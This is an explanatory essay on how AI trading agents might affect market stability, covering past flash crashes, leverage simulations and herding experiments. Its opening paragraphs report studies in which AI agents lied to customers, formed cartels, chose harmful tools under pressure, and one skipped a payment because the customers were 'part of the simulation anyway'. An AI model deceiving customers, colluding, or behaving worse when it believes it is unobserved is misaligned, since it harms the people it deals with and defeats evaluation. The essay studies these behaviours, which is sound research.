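The prompt can't fully explain the agents' behaviour. El and Zou told their models to be truthful, yet some became less accurate after training. In the arena, GPT-5.5 refused to join cartels while Fable 5 started them in the same games, so the models' training must matter too. The prompt's threat of shutdown and its order to do "whatever it takes" could still explain much of the behaviour, and a fair test would vary both.

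Researchers could run one model with and without rivals, each time under both a ruthless prompt and one that asks for honest profit. If the lying stops under the honest prompt whether or not there are rivals, the prompt was the main cause. If an agent told to be honest lies more when it has rivals, competition is at least partly responsible. Adding public reviews to half of the runs would test the effect of reputation. Researchers could then give agents trained on sales a new prompt and new customers. If the agents keep lying after both changes, they learned the habit in training.

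These results are harder to interpret because the agents were aware of being in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Experiments also need to control for financial pressure. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated small businesses that often went bankrupt, and found that the pressure to recover losses could change which tools agents chose, including harmful ones that the researchers had made available. An agent may therefore behave well while it is winning and badly once a rival takes its customers, even if its prompt stays the same.

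Outside the laboratory, owners choose their agents' prompts. Hadfield and Koh point out that people have long gained an advantage by sending a tougher negotiator than themselves, and that setting an AI agent's preferences gives owners far more freedom than looking for a human who already has the right ones. They worry that this could become a race to the bottom in which both sides lose deals they would have wanted. If ruthless prompts earn more, competing owners will tend to write them.

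## What the flash crashes of automated markets show

The evidence that learning agents destabilise markets comes mostly from simulations, but simpler trading programs have already taken part in several real crashes. Investigators know most about the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen.

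### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Prices had been falling all day amid worries about European government debt, and buyers were getting scarcer. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume each minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

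In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report that about 99 E-mini contracts were traded per second over the previous three days. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed well over two hours to finish. Instead, it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, nearly five times as fast, because trading was so heavy across the whole market.

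Heavy trading didn't mean that many people wanted to own the contracts. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the US futures regulator (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released jointly that September. It says that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds, traded more than 27,000 contracts in the last 14 seconds before the exchange paused trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts around, which the staff compared to a game of hot potato. Trades like these raised the volume, which led the fund's program to try to sell more, but they didn't bring in anyone who would keep what it sold.

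| Eastern time | What happened | Where the pressure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | Prices fall and buy orders thin out | Outside news and traders' caution |
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling | One investor's decision to hedge, and a selling rule based on volume |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders and others buy; arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell shares, so the pressure spreads | Inside the market |
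| 2:41 to 2:45:28 | High-frequency traders resell; buy orders shrink to under 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning | Inside the market |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds | A rule of the exchange |
| From 2:45:33 | Buyers return and the E-mini recovers | Inside the market |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Accenture shares go from about $40 to one cent and back | Inside the market, including customers' automatic sell orders |
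| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the drop | |

Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's records of every E-mini trade, labelled by account, to sort more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern. They classified 16 as high-frequency traders based on their trading in the three days before the crash, so the crash couldn't influence the choice.

Those 16 traders were very good at selling just before the price fell. On the earlier days they made about 34% of all sales to buyers with orders already waiting, but 55% of such sales in the last 100 contracts traded before each drop. They did much the same on 6 May. The statistical relationship between price changes and their holdings didn't change significantly while prices were collapsing, although the slower market makers did change their behaviour.

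The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Those limits protect a firm from large losses, but the fund was trying to sell far more than these traders would hold.

Prices dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered, without any matching news. This drop and recovery came from the selling rule, the quick reselling and the disappearance of buyers. Outside news can explain why the market did badly that afternoon, and a wish to hedge can explain the large sale, but neither explains the sudden drop and recovery. As far as anyone has shown, the high-frequency programs were working normally.

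### The seller, or the traders who left

According to the official explanation, the sell program caused the crash in a market that was already fragile. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, reach a similar conclusion using data on every order and cancellation in the E-mini, not just completed trades. They also built a small simulation. When the price quickly falls two steps, their high-frequency traders sell to everyone bidding at the best price, then offer to buy one step lower. All other traders act at random. Aldrich and colleagues varied the random traders' share of activity and ran each market 100 times, for the equivalent of 17 minutes. They counted a price move of 5% within about a minute as a crash.

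| Share of activity from other traders | Crashes with balanced buying and selling | Crashes with about 9% more selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 40% | 62% | 76% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

Extra selling makes crashes more likely in every row shown, but the departure of ordinary traders has a much larger effect. Even with no large seller, reducing their share from 80% to 60% raises the crash rate from 0 to 45%.

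I wouldn't read these percentages as forecasts, since real markets don't crash every half hour. The researchers also chose how many ordinary traders took part, so the simulation leaves out an important effect of rapidly falling prices, which probably drove real traders out of the market.

If the sell program caused the crash, the obvious remedy is a price limit on programs that sell by volume. But limiting one seller won't be enough if the departure of buyers mattered more, because another large order will eventually arrive in a thin market.

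### Markets that came apart

A large seller of E-minis normally reaches buyers in other markets through arbitrageurs, who buy the cheap contracts and sell similar assets elsewhere. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, argues that this link weakened on 6 May, so the seller could reach only the buyers in one market. Seconds before the crash, prices for the same asset began to differ unusually between trading venues.

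Menkveld's co-author Bart Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose links broke first were the first to crash. At the widest gap, sellers were offering E-minis for more than 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, so an arbitrageur should have been able to profit easily by buying E-minis and selling SPY. Waddell & Reed did most of its selling after the links broke, and Yueshen estimates that this cost the firm between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, roughly 2 to 6% of the whole order.

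This is a good explanation of why the fund got such bad prices. It's harder to establish that the broken links caused the crash, because very fast trading could also make prices differ between venues. *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen's published paper, calls the evidence "suggestive".

Aldrich and colleagues found a reporting delay that might explain the break. From 2:42:45, some SPY trades made away from the public exchanges appeared late in the shared price feed, without a label saying so. The delay grew to 90 seconds, the legal maximum at the time. The late trades got their label at 2:46:18, around when the recovery began. Prices in the feed differed by more than 50 cents in 878 quarter-second intervals that day. On the other days in their sample, this happened once at most.

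It made sense for a program to stop trading when it couldn't determine which price was current. So the five-second pause may have helped partly by giving the late reports time to clear, though Aldrich and colleagues stress that this is tentative. US rules now allow much less delay in reporting.

Menkveld and Yueshen suggest monitoring price gaps between venues as an early warning of a crash. A few seconds' notice is too short for a person to act on, but it is enough for a program. However, if every program stopped buying in response to the same warning, they could together cause the crash it was meant to predict.

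### The man in London

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) says Sarao's program ran for more than four hours on 6 May. Its fake sell orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all visible sell orders. Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers.

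The admission was part of a settlement, though, so it isn't independent evidence about what caused the crash. The timing also fits poorly with the claim that Sarao caused it, because he cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. His orders were worth only about a twentieth as much as Waddell & Reed's and were several price steps away from the current price. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders that far away have almost no effect on later prices, and they consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash.

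FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* makes the simpler objection that Sarao did this thousands of times and the market didn't crash on the other days. That rules out spoofing as a sufficient cause, but spoofing that is harmless in a healthy market might still set off a crash in a weak one. Aldrich and colleagues admit that they can't exclude this, because some programs may have been reading those distant orders and withdrawing from the market in response.

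By January 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that Sarao's trades "may have contributed" to the crash. He received a year of home detention after helping the government catch other cheats.

If one man really could crash the US stock market with a few hundred million dollars of fake orders, arresting him wouldn't fix the market, though punishing spoofers is still worthwhile because they cheat the people they trade with. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, where the parts interact in complicated ways with little slack between them. It says that the firms buying from Waddell & Reed were using similar algorithms, which pushed prices in the same direction. If that's right, finding a culprit matters less than building in slack, such as trading pauses and larger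 reserves of willing buyers.

I find it most convincing that the crash came from a large, careless sale combined with a shortage of buyers. The broken links fit this explanation, and the spoofing probably played a small part at most. But nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of these factors to test how much it mattered.

### Similar funds, a strange rally and a broken program

The losses of August 2007 are a clearer case of similar strategies failing together. Many quantitative hedge funds used statistics to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short (borrow and sell, hoping to buy them back for less). When a fund closes such a portfolio, it sells the shares it bought and buys back the ones it shorted. Those trades push prices against every fund that made the same choices, even if the overall market hardly moves.

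Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007*, suggest that one or more large portfolios unwound their positions in a hurry, perhaps because a lender had demanded cash. The resulting losses put pressure on other funds with similar holdings. In a follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) date a small unwinding to the morning of 1 August and a longer one to 6 August. They think that traders who normally bought from hurried sellers began to withdraw on 8 August. They simulated the strategies and did not have the funds' own trading records, so the identity of the first seller is a guess. But the episode shows that a spiral among computerised strategies can take days.

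On 15 October 2014, something similar to a flash crash happened in US government bonds, but with prices rising first. They jumped and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning. The yield on the ten-year bond, which moves the opposite way to its price, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but a joint report by US agencies found no single cause for those twelve minutes. This was one of the biggest and busiest markets in the world, so having many traders doesn't rule out such moves. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that these moves may be part of a "new normal".

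On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and old code on that server sent unintended orders. The prices of some shares swung wildly, but Knight itself suffered most of the damage.

Knight is the wrong example to cite as a warning about agents reacting to one another. Better testing, or a switch that someone was ready to use, could have saved the firm. It's much less clear what testing would have found in the 2010 programs, since each was doing roughly what its owner wanted.

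### Rule-driven selling in 2025 and 2026

The crypto crash of October 2025 began with news from outside the markets, and forced sales within them made it much worse. On 10 October, President Trump threatened large new tariffs on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell. Many traders had borrowed heavily to bet on rising prices. Crypto exchanges automatically close such bets once the trader's collateral gets too low, so the fall set off the same loop of forced sales as in the earlier example of the indebted funds. Some exchanges also closed winning bets because the losing side could no longer pay.

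Prices also diverged between markets in this crash. On Binance, the largest exchange, USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell far below that while it stayed near a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own prices, so it liquidated some customers' positions because of a price that existed only on Binance. The total size of the liquidations is hard to determine because some exchanges publish only part of their data.

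The stock sell-off of November 2026 was slower. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Two kinds of fund sell by rule on such days. A volatility-targeting fund holds fewer shares when prices swing more, so if its measure of volatility doubles, it sells about half its shares. A fund that promises twice the market's daily return has to sell shares worth about 11% of its capital after a 5.5% fall, usually near the close.

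It is unclear how much the funds' selling added to the fall. The best available figures cover individual investors instead. International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026) reports Vanda Research data showing that these investors had sold a net $338 million of individual US shares with less than an hour of trading left. They then bought more than $100 million in the last ten minutes and finished the day with net sales of $151 million. Individual investors usually buy when prices drop, so the market lacked their usual support for most of the day. But these sums are tiny for the US stock market, and they do not measure how much the funds sold.

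There was also plenty of real news in those weeks. Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street* (2026) includes an election-night U-turn and a spy scandal. The fall didn't reverse, either. The Nasdaq closed at 24,315 on 5 November and was slightly lower, at 24,187, on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*. Selling rules may have made the fall on 5 November worse, but investors seem to have changed their minds about what these companies were worth.

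### Would learning agents do better or worse?

Nobody has yet attributed any of these crashes to learning agents, but that doesn't show that none were involved. Even Kirilenko and colleagues, who had unusually good records, could see which account made each trade but not how the account's program worked.

The old crashes are still useful evidence, because buyers who hold only briefly and traders who all sell at once can appear however a program chooses its orders. The comparison is weaker for agents that learn from a crash. The high-frequency traders of 2010 kept to their usual pattern while prices fell, whereas a learning agent might change its behaviour during the crash and might also behave differently in the next one.

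Some of that learning would probably make things worse:

- An agent that sold late and lost money has a reason to sell earlier next time. If many agents learn this, a smaller fall is enough to start the rush.
- Buying during a fall often loses money at first. Dou and colleagues' simulated traders gave up large orders after a few unlucky losses, and agents that gave up buying in the same way would be missing when a market needed them.
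- A planning agent could learn where other traders' automatic sell orders are, push the price down to set them off, and buy back more cheaply.

Learning agents may handle large sales better than Waddell & Reed's program did. An agent rewarded for the price it got, and able to see the effects of its own orders, should have slowed down long before it cost its owner $100 million. That would have weakened the feedback loop between volume and selling. After truly bad news, though, such an agent might sell faster instead, because waiting is expensive.

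Buying at the bottom was also very profitable in 2010, so agents that could recognise a fall without news might step in sooner. But the authorities may have taught the wrong lesson when the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The cancellations were fair to customers who had sold good shares for a penny, but traders who had bought those shares got nothing for the risk they took. An agent trained on that record would learn not to buy during such a fall.

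The biggest problem is that agents have few real crashes to learn from. Developers will have to add simulated ones, and what the agents learn from those will depend heavily on whether the simulated buyers return to the market.

Agents built on language models are also too slow for hot-potato trading, at least for now. They could make a few decisions in the four and a half minutes of the 2010 fall, but its last 14 seconds would be over before many of them had finished reasoning. They're more likely to choose the strategies and risk limits that faster programs follow. If several of them decided to cut the same positions, I'd expect the result to look more like August 2007 than May 2010, with days of losses that each fund at first mistakes for its own bad luck.

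## What simulated economies show about many similar agents acting at once

Researchers can rerun a simulated market crash with one group of traders removed, which they can't do with a real one. An agent-based model is a computer program in which many participants follow set rules and their combined orders determine the price. Despite the name, the participants needn't use AI, and most are just a few lines of code, such as an instruction to buy whenever the price is below 1.

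To build such a model, a researcher chooses the kinds of participant, writes a rule for each, gives each some starting money and decides how orders move the price. In each period the participants see the price and place orders, the program works out a new price, and everyone's gains and losses carry over to the next. After thousands of periods, the researcher changes one setting, such as the limit on borrowing, and runs the simulation again. Danielsson and Uthemann could find an exact solution to their run-or-stay game because its traders move only once. An agent-based model can include traders who differ from one another, go broke and get replaced, but it only shows what happens under the settings the researcher has tried.

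### Crashes without bad news

*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) uses a model like this to study borrowing. The market has one asset with a true value of 1. Noise traders buy and sell almost at random, but their trades tend to push the price slightly back towards that value. Ten investment funds know the true value and buy only when the price is below it, borrowing if they want to hold more than their own capital can buy. A bank caps each fund's leverage and demands repayment from any fund that exceeds the cap. Savers move their money to the funds with the best recent returns.

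Suppose a fund holds assets worth its own capital when the price is 0.90, twice its capital at 0.80 and three times its capital at 0.70. If its bank caps leverage at 3, the fund keeps buying until the price falls to 0.70. Any further fall puts it over the cap, so it has to sell when it thinks the asset is the best bargain.

Funds that couldn't borrow made prices slightly less volatile. When leverage was capped at 10, large falls became far more common than a bell curve would predict, a pattern economists call a fat tail. On a bell curve, a fall of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than a fall of three, but in the simulation, doubling the size of a large fall made it only about six times rarer.

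All the biggest price falls came when funds had borrowed up to their cap. In the crashes that Thurner and colleagues examined closely, the noise traders were doing nothing unusual, but the funds had borrowed so much that an ordinary dip set off the selling. In one run, two separate crashes wiped out all but the two most cautious funds.

Competition made this worse. Funds that borrowed more earned more in calm periods and attracted more of the savers' money, so borrowing rose gradually until a crash removed the funds that had borrowed most. Careful lending by each bank didn't always help. When the banks lowered the cap after volatile periods, they all called in their loans at the same time, and more funds defaulted than under a fixed cap of between 7 and 15, even though the adjustable cap was never higher than the fixed one.

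*The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) models a bank that limits its value-at-risk, the loss it should exceed only rarely. If the bank assumes that returns follow a bell curve, this rule sets its leverage at about 0.4 divided by its estimate of volatility. Its leverage is therefore about 10 when the estimate is 4% and about 20 when it is 2%. The bank estimates volatility from recent prices, so it borrows and buys more when the market has been calm.

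The simplest version of the model has no randomness, yet it crashes repeatedly. As old price swings count for less in the bank's estimate of volatility, the bank borrows more, and its own buying can push the price up by about 5% a period. The estimate is lowest just before the crash, when it is so low that these price rises are enough to increase it. The bank then has to sell, the price drops, the estimate jumps and the bank has to sell more.

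The model has only one bank, because Aymanns and Farmer reason that identical banks would act like one large bank. That's correct, but it means they assume perfect similarity, so the model can't show how much it would help if banks followed different rules. They did test other rules for the bank. A low enough fixed cap on leverage curbed the cycle. Letting the bank borrow more when volatility rose also worked, but only if the bank wasn't already taking too much risk.

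### How many independent investors there are

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI agents that manage people's savings. In this model, each client's agent forms views on 20 shares, checks the client's risk every day and trades. Half the agents sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% cut a client's holdings by half after a loss of more than 15%. The underlying price movements come from 8,312 days of real returns on large US companies.

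There may be millions of clients, but there are only a few AI providers. For a large number of clients, Kohli calculates how many independent investors would produce the same variation in views:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

Here h is the share of the variation that is specific to each client, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all AI models. H measures how concentrated the providers are, from near 0 for many small ones to 1 for a monopoly. Kohli sets H at 0.66, because one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and uses 0.48 for ρ and 0.4 for h. The formula then gives 2.0. Even an unlimited number of equal providers would raise this only to 3.5, because the variation common to all models would remain.

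The figure of 2.0 is less certain than it looks, because Kohli gives no source for the value of h. Elsewhere Kohli tries values from 0.2 to 0.9, for which the formula gives anywhere from 1.5 to 12 independent investors.

The value of ρ comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. The models shared almost half of the remaining variation. More capable models agreed more with one another, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds for real trading agents, buying models from several suppliers would do little to prevent a monoculture.

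But the scenarios also varied in recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, so sensible reactions to those would also count as correlation. People might agree just as much, but Ross and colleagues didn't test any people. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model. The link with capability rests on 21 pairs made from only seven models, which provide much less evidence than 21 separate observations would.

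### Changing the selling rules

Kohli also calculates how automatic selling enlarges a fall. If each fall in price causes enough selling to produce a further fall κ times as large, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ) times the original. A κ of 0.5 doubles the fall, roughly as in the earlier worked example of the indebted fund. A κ of 0.95 multiplies it by 20, and at a κ of 1 the fall never stops.

That formula assumes the price moves in proportion to sales. In practice, four times as much selling tends to move the price only about twice as far. Kohli's full model includes this effect, which makes the cascades limit themselves. Even in a harsher test with proportional price moves, where every agent had a selling rule and agents managed 20% of the market, the estimated κ reached only 0.06. So most of the damage in this model comes from many agents reacting to the same signal at once, and little comes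 from sales that trigger more sales.

Kohli measures the damage by the five-day fall in the share index, caused by the agents alone, that happens only 1% of the time. This fall is 0.6% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.4% when they manage 5% and 2.2% when they manage 15%. These falls are roughly 1.5 to 2 times as large as those caused by automated advisers with the same views that review each client only once a month. Overall volatility hardly changes, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the problem.

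The effect is largest in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed past crises, agents managing 10% of the market made the 2020 pandemic crash about 8.6 percentage points deeper. They made the 2008 decline slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before prices reached the bottom.

Kohli then tried several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Change | Effect on the rare five-day fall |
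|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | no clear change |
| Twice as much personal variation in views | +6% |
| A lot of random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Diversifying the agents' views doesn't help, because those views mostly move money from one share to another. The whole index falls when risk rules make agents cut their total holdings together. Giving agents different settings works best against selling triggered by volatility, and slowing their trading works best against selling triggered by losses. Combining the two remedies had no measurable cost to clients. Wang and Saxena (2026) also found that selling rules affect crashes. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 400 agents that sold when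 prices fell deepened a simulated crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

Kohli's finding about providers depends heavily on how the model separates views from risk rules. In the model, a client's AI provider affects the agent's opinion of each share but not the volatility at which it sells. In reality, a client might ask a chatbot to choose that volatility threshold, and clients of the same chatbot might get similar answers. Using more providers could then make the selling rules more varied too.

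Diversity also helps in Kohli's own model when one provider's agents are badly wrong. When a provider's agents were falsely pessimistic, they lowered the index by about 1.1% if the provider served 80% of clients, compared with 0.2% if it served only 10%.

### Do language models follow the herd?

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, so the simulation can't show how a language model would trade. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this by repeating a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 financial professionals with 32 AI agents. They ran it on four models: Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Claude.

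The asset in the experiment is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the current price and all earlier trades, and say what they would do with each signal. Herding means following the crowd regardless of the signal.

In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders do best by following their own signals. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the market maker doubts that there is any news at all and adjusts the price too little. Earlier trades then contain information that the price doesn't, and copying them can pay. Hansen and Lee (2026), in slides under the same title, give a detailed breakdown for this version:

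| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Herding would have been profitable | 40% | 37% | 82% |

The agents avoided herding largely because they mistakenly failed to take earlier trades into account when valuing the asset. In one round, four of the six earlier decisions were purchases and only one was a sale, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 planned to sell because it reasoned that a blue signal made the asset worth 30, but given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even with that signal. Agents that knew when herding would pay earned about four times as much on average. Firms will presumably try to correct such an expensive mistake, and the corrected agents would herd far more than the professionals did.

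The results also depended on the signals' colours, which shouldn't matter. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%, and Claude 3.5 got every decision the wrong way round. These models are old, and newer ones may handle both the colours and the trading history better.

Agents that rarely herd could still trade alike. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, every trader gets a separate signal. In the risk monoculture that Danielsson and Uthemann describe, agents would share much the same signal and trade together without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee say that monoculture is a different problem from herding, and they didn't test it.

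Other experiments give mixed results on whether language models trade more sensibly than people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices in markets of 20 identical agents stayed close to the asset's true value, with few bubbles, but the agents' strategies varied less than people's. Garcia (2026) reported in a talk that LLM investors' demand for a stock was 45% lower after it went viral, whereas people tend to buy more. However, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that LLM traders were worse than people at reaching the competitive price in an auction where buyers and sellers both made offers.

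Agents that agree can make market prices more or less accurate, depending on whether the agents are right. Ross and colleagues put LLM agents into a simulated market where the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value when there were more LLM agents. The researchers then showed every agent the same comments, which said that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of LLM agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times what random traders alone produced.

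This was a harsh test, because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower value and the market had no better-informed investors to take the other side. The result still supports the worry about shared information. So does Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, which links herding to overlap in the material agents look up.

Agents can act alike even without sharing a model or a news source. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) describes a game in which investors in a fund can leave early for a small, certain payment or stay for a larger one that depends partly on what the others do. When the fund might default, Q-learning agents leave too often because after a few defaults they undervalue staying, according to an ECB research bulletin. The same bias made Dou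 and colleagues' simulated traders give up large orders. Any group of Q-learners could have it, even if competing firms had trained them separately. LLM investors in the same game held more varied beliefs, so their behaviour was harder to predict.

### What a realistic-looking simulation proves

One objection is that people who design a simulation can choose rules that produce the crash they want. Thurner and colleagues admit that their choice of rule for the funds is fairly arbitrary. If the funds never sold into a falling market, and handed their shares to the bank when they failed, the feedback would disappear. The results also depend on the return savers demand. If that return is too low, the funds grow so rich that prices never fall far, and if it's too high, the funds are too small to matter. They chose a value in between.

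The usual defence of these models is that a good one also reproduces patterns from real markets that nobody wrote into its rules, such as fat tails and clustered volatility, the tendency of turbulent days to follow one another. *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) points out that the fat tails in the leverage model vanish when the funds can't borrow. Thurner and colleagues found that the tails in their simulations match those of US shares when the leverage cap is about 7.5, which they say was also the legal limit for US share trading, though perhaps by coincidence.

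However, very different models can pass this test. TwinMarket, a simulated stock market described in *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), has LLM investors that read news and talk on a social network, and it also produces fat tails and clustered volatility. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) checked the leverage result in another simulated market and confirmed only half of it. More leverage produced fatter tails but hardly affected the clustering, which appeared when the price was only weakly tied to the asset's true value.

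The test is almost useless for Kohli's model because the model reuses real returns, so it looks as realistic with no agents as it does when agents manage 15% of the market. Better evidence is that the combined remedy still reduced the rare falls by 59% to 70% under 14 different sets of assumptions. But none of those assumptions allowed for other investors buying what the agents were selling, or for the AI provider influencing the risk rules.

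Using language models as the traders doesn't remove the problem. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) ran them through a simulated year of trading and found that they only partly behaved as theories of human investors predict, so they are doubtful stand-ins for people. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, treats simulations as a source of hypotheses, which seems about right. The leverage models are convincing evidence that sensible rules can cause a crash, but we can't use them to estimate how often this will happen. Real data could refute some of their predictions, such as Thurner and colleagues' claim that fat tails should grow and shrink with leverage.

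### What to measure in real agents

Brokers already hold much of the data that would help settle the dispute. Kohli suggests dividing each client's net trade by that client's typical trade size, then adding up the results each day. With 1,000 independent clients, the total would typically be about 32 in either direction, because most trades would cancel out. If the total were typically 700, the clients would be trading like about two independent investors (1,000² divided by 700²). Brokers could combine their totals without revealing anyone's trades.

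Researchers need to measure how closely agents' sales match on days when the market falls sharply, because those days matter most and an average over all days would hide them. They should count money leaving the market separately from money moving between shares. They also need the same figures for human clients, since people sell together too.

If agents on different models sold together much more than people did on those days, that would strongly support the pessimists. If their orders mostly cancelled out, or if they bought, the optimists would have the better case, at least about crashes. If agents sold together only when they had similar risk settings, that would support the view that design determines the outcome. A broker could test this by randomly varying the settings among clients who agreed to take part.

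Individual agents' records could be a misleading guide to the whole market. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) proves that one simple type of herd-following agent can have only short spells of heavy losses, because it sells a little more in each bad period until it has nothing left. But more herding makes the whole market's bad spells longer. The size of the agents' holdings also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) build a single measure of risk from how many traders use AI, how correlated they are, how strongly their predictions feed back into the market and how far orders move prices.

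Researchers would also have to find out which models the agents actually use. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), the agents in charge of trading came from four model families, but all four delegated their research to the same few models, and GPT-5.5 alone did about 60% of it. An outage or update at a shared model would be a useful natural experiment. If agents from several companies changed how they traded on the day it happened, they were probably relying on that model.

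## Whether these risks are harder to govern than outside shocks

For centuries, governments have dealt with earthquakes, wars and failed harvests mostly by preparing for the damage rather than trying to stop the cause. When the danger comes from inside a market, the agents in it can react to those preparations.

### Preparing for a shock nobody can stop

The simplest preparation is a buffer. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 12 can lose 5 and still have 7 left, so it needn't call in loans just when its customers are in trouble. But banks can be reluctant to let a buffer shrink. In July 2026 the Bank of England outlined proposals to give banks more freedom to use their buffers after a period of stress, according to Hedgeweek.

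Insurance spreads a loss over many people. Suppose 10,000 households insure homes worth $200,000 each, and each home has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year. On average, ten will burn each year. If each household pays an annual premium of $400, the premiums cover 20 fires. If the fires are independent, more than 20 will happen in only about one year in 600.

In a stress test, regulators ask banks to estimate their losses in a given disaster. The Bank of England's 2025 test assumed that house prices fell by 28% and unemployment reached 8.5%. A bank that would run short of capital has to strengthen itself in advance. If a sound bank still can't raise cash in a crisis, the central bank can lend to it against good collateral so it doesn't have to dump its assets.

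Protections against outside shocks are easier to design because they don't affect the cause of the shock. Insuring houses above a fault doesn't make it slip more often. Cheap flood insurance can persuade people to build on a flood plain, but it doesn't change how much rain falls.

Trading agents can change a shock by anticipating the official response. If they expect emergency lending, they may borrow more, and if they expect a trading halt, they may sell sooner. A stress test with a fixed disaster also misses the losses that firms inflict on one another. In 2024 the Bank of England published an exercise in which about 50 financial firms responded to a hypothetical crisis in rounds, learning as they went how the others had acted. Some funds had counted on borrowing from banks that didn't intend to lend to them. Breeden thinks AI makes such exercises more important. Claims Journal's *Bank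 of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Bank was considering a test of AI's own effects.

### Forecasting

The US Geological Survey estimated a 72% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area over the 30 years from 2014. Scientists can estimate these odds, though not the exact day, because faults behave much as they did a century ago. Publishing the estimate doesn't change the odds. Past flash crashes are a worse guide to future ones because firms keep replacing their trading programs. And if a trusted authority announced a 72% chance of a crash by Friday, many traders would sell before then, which would change the odds.

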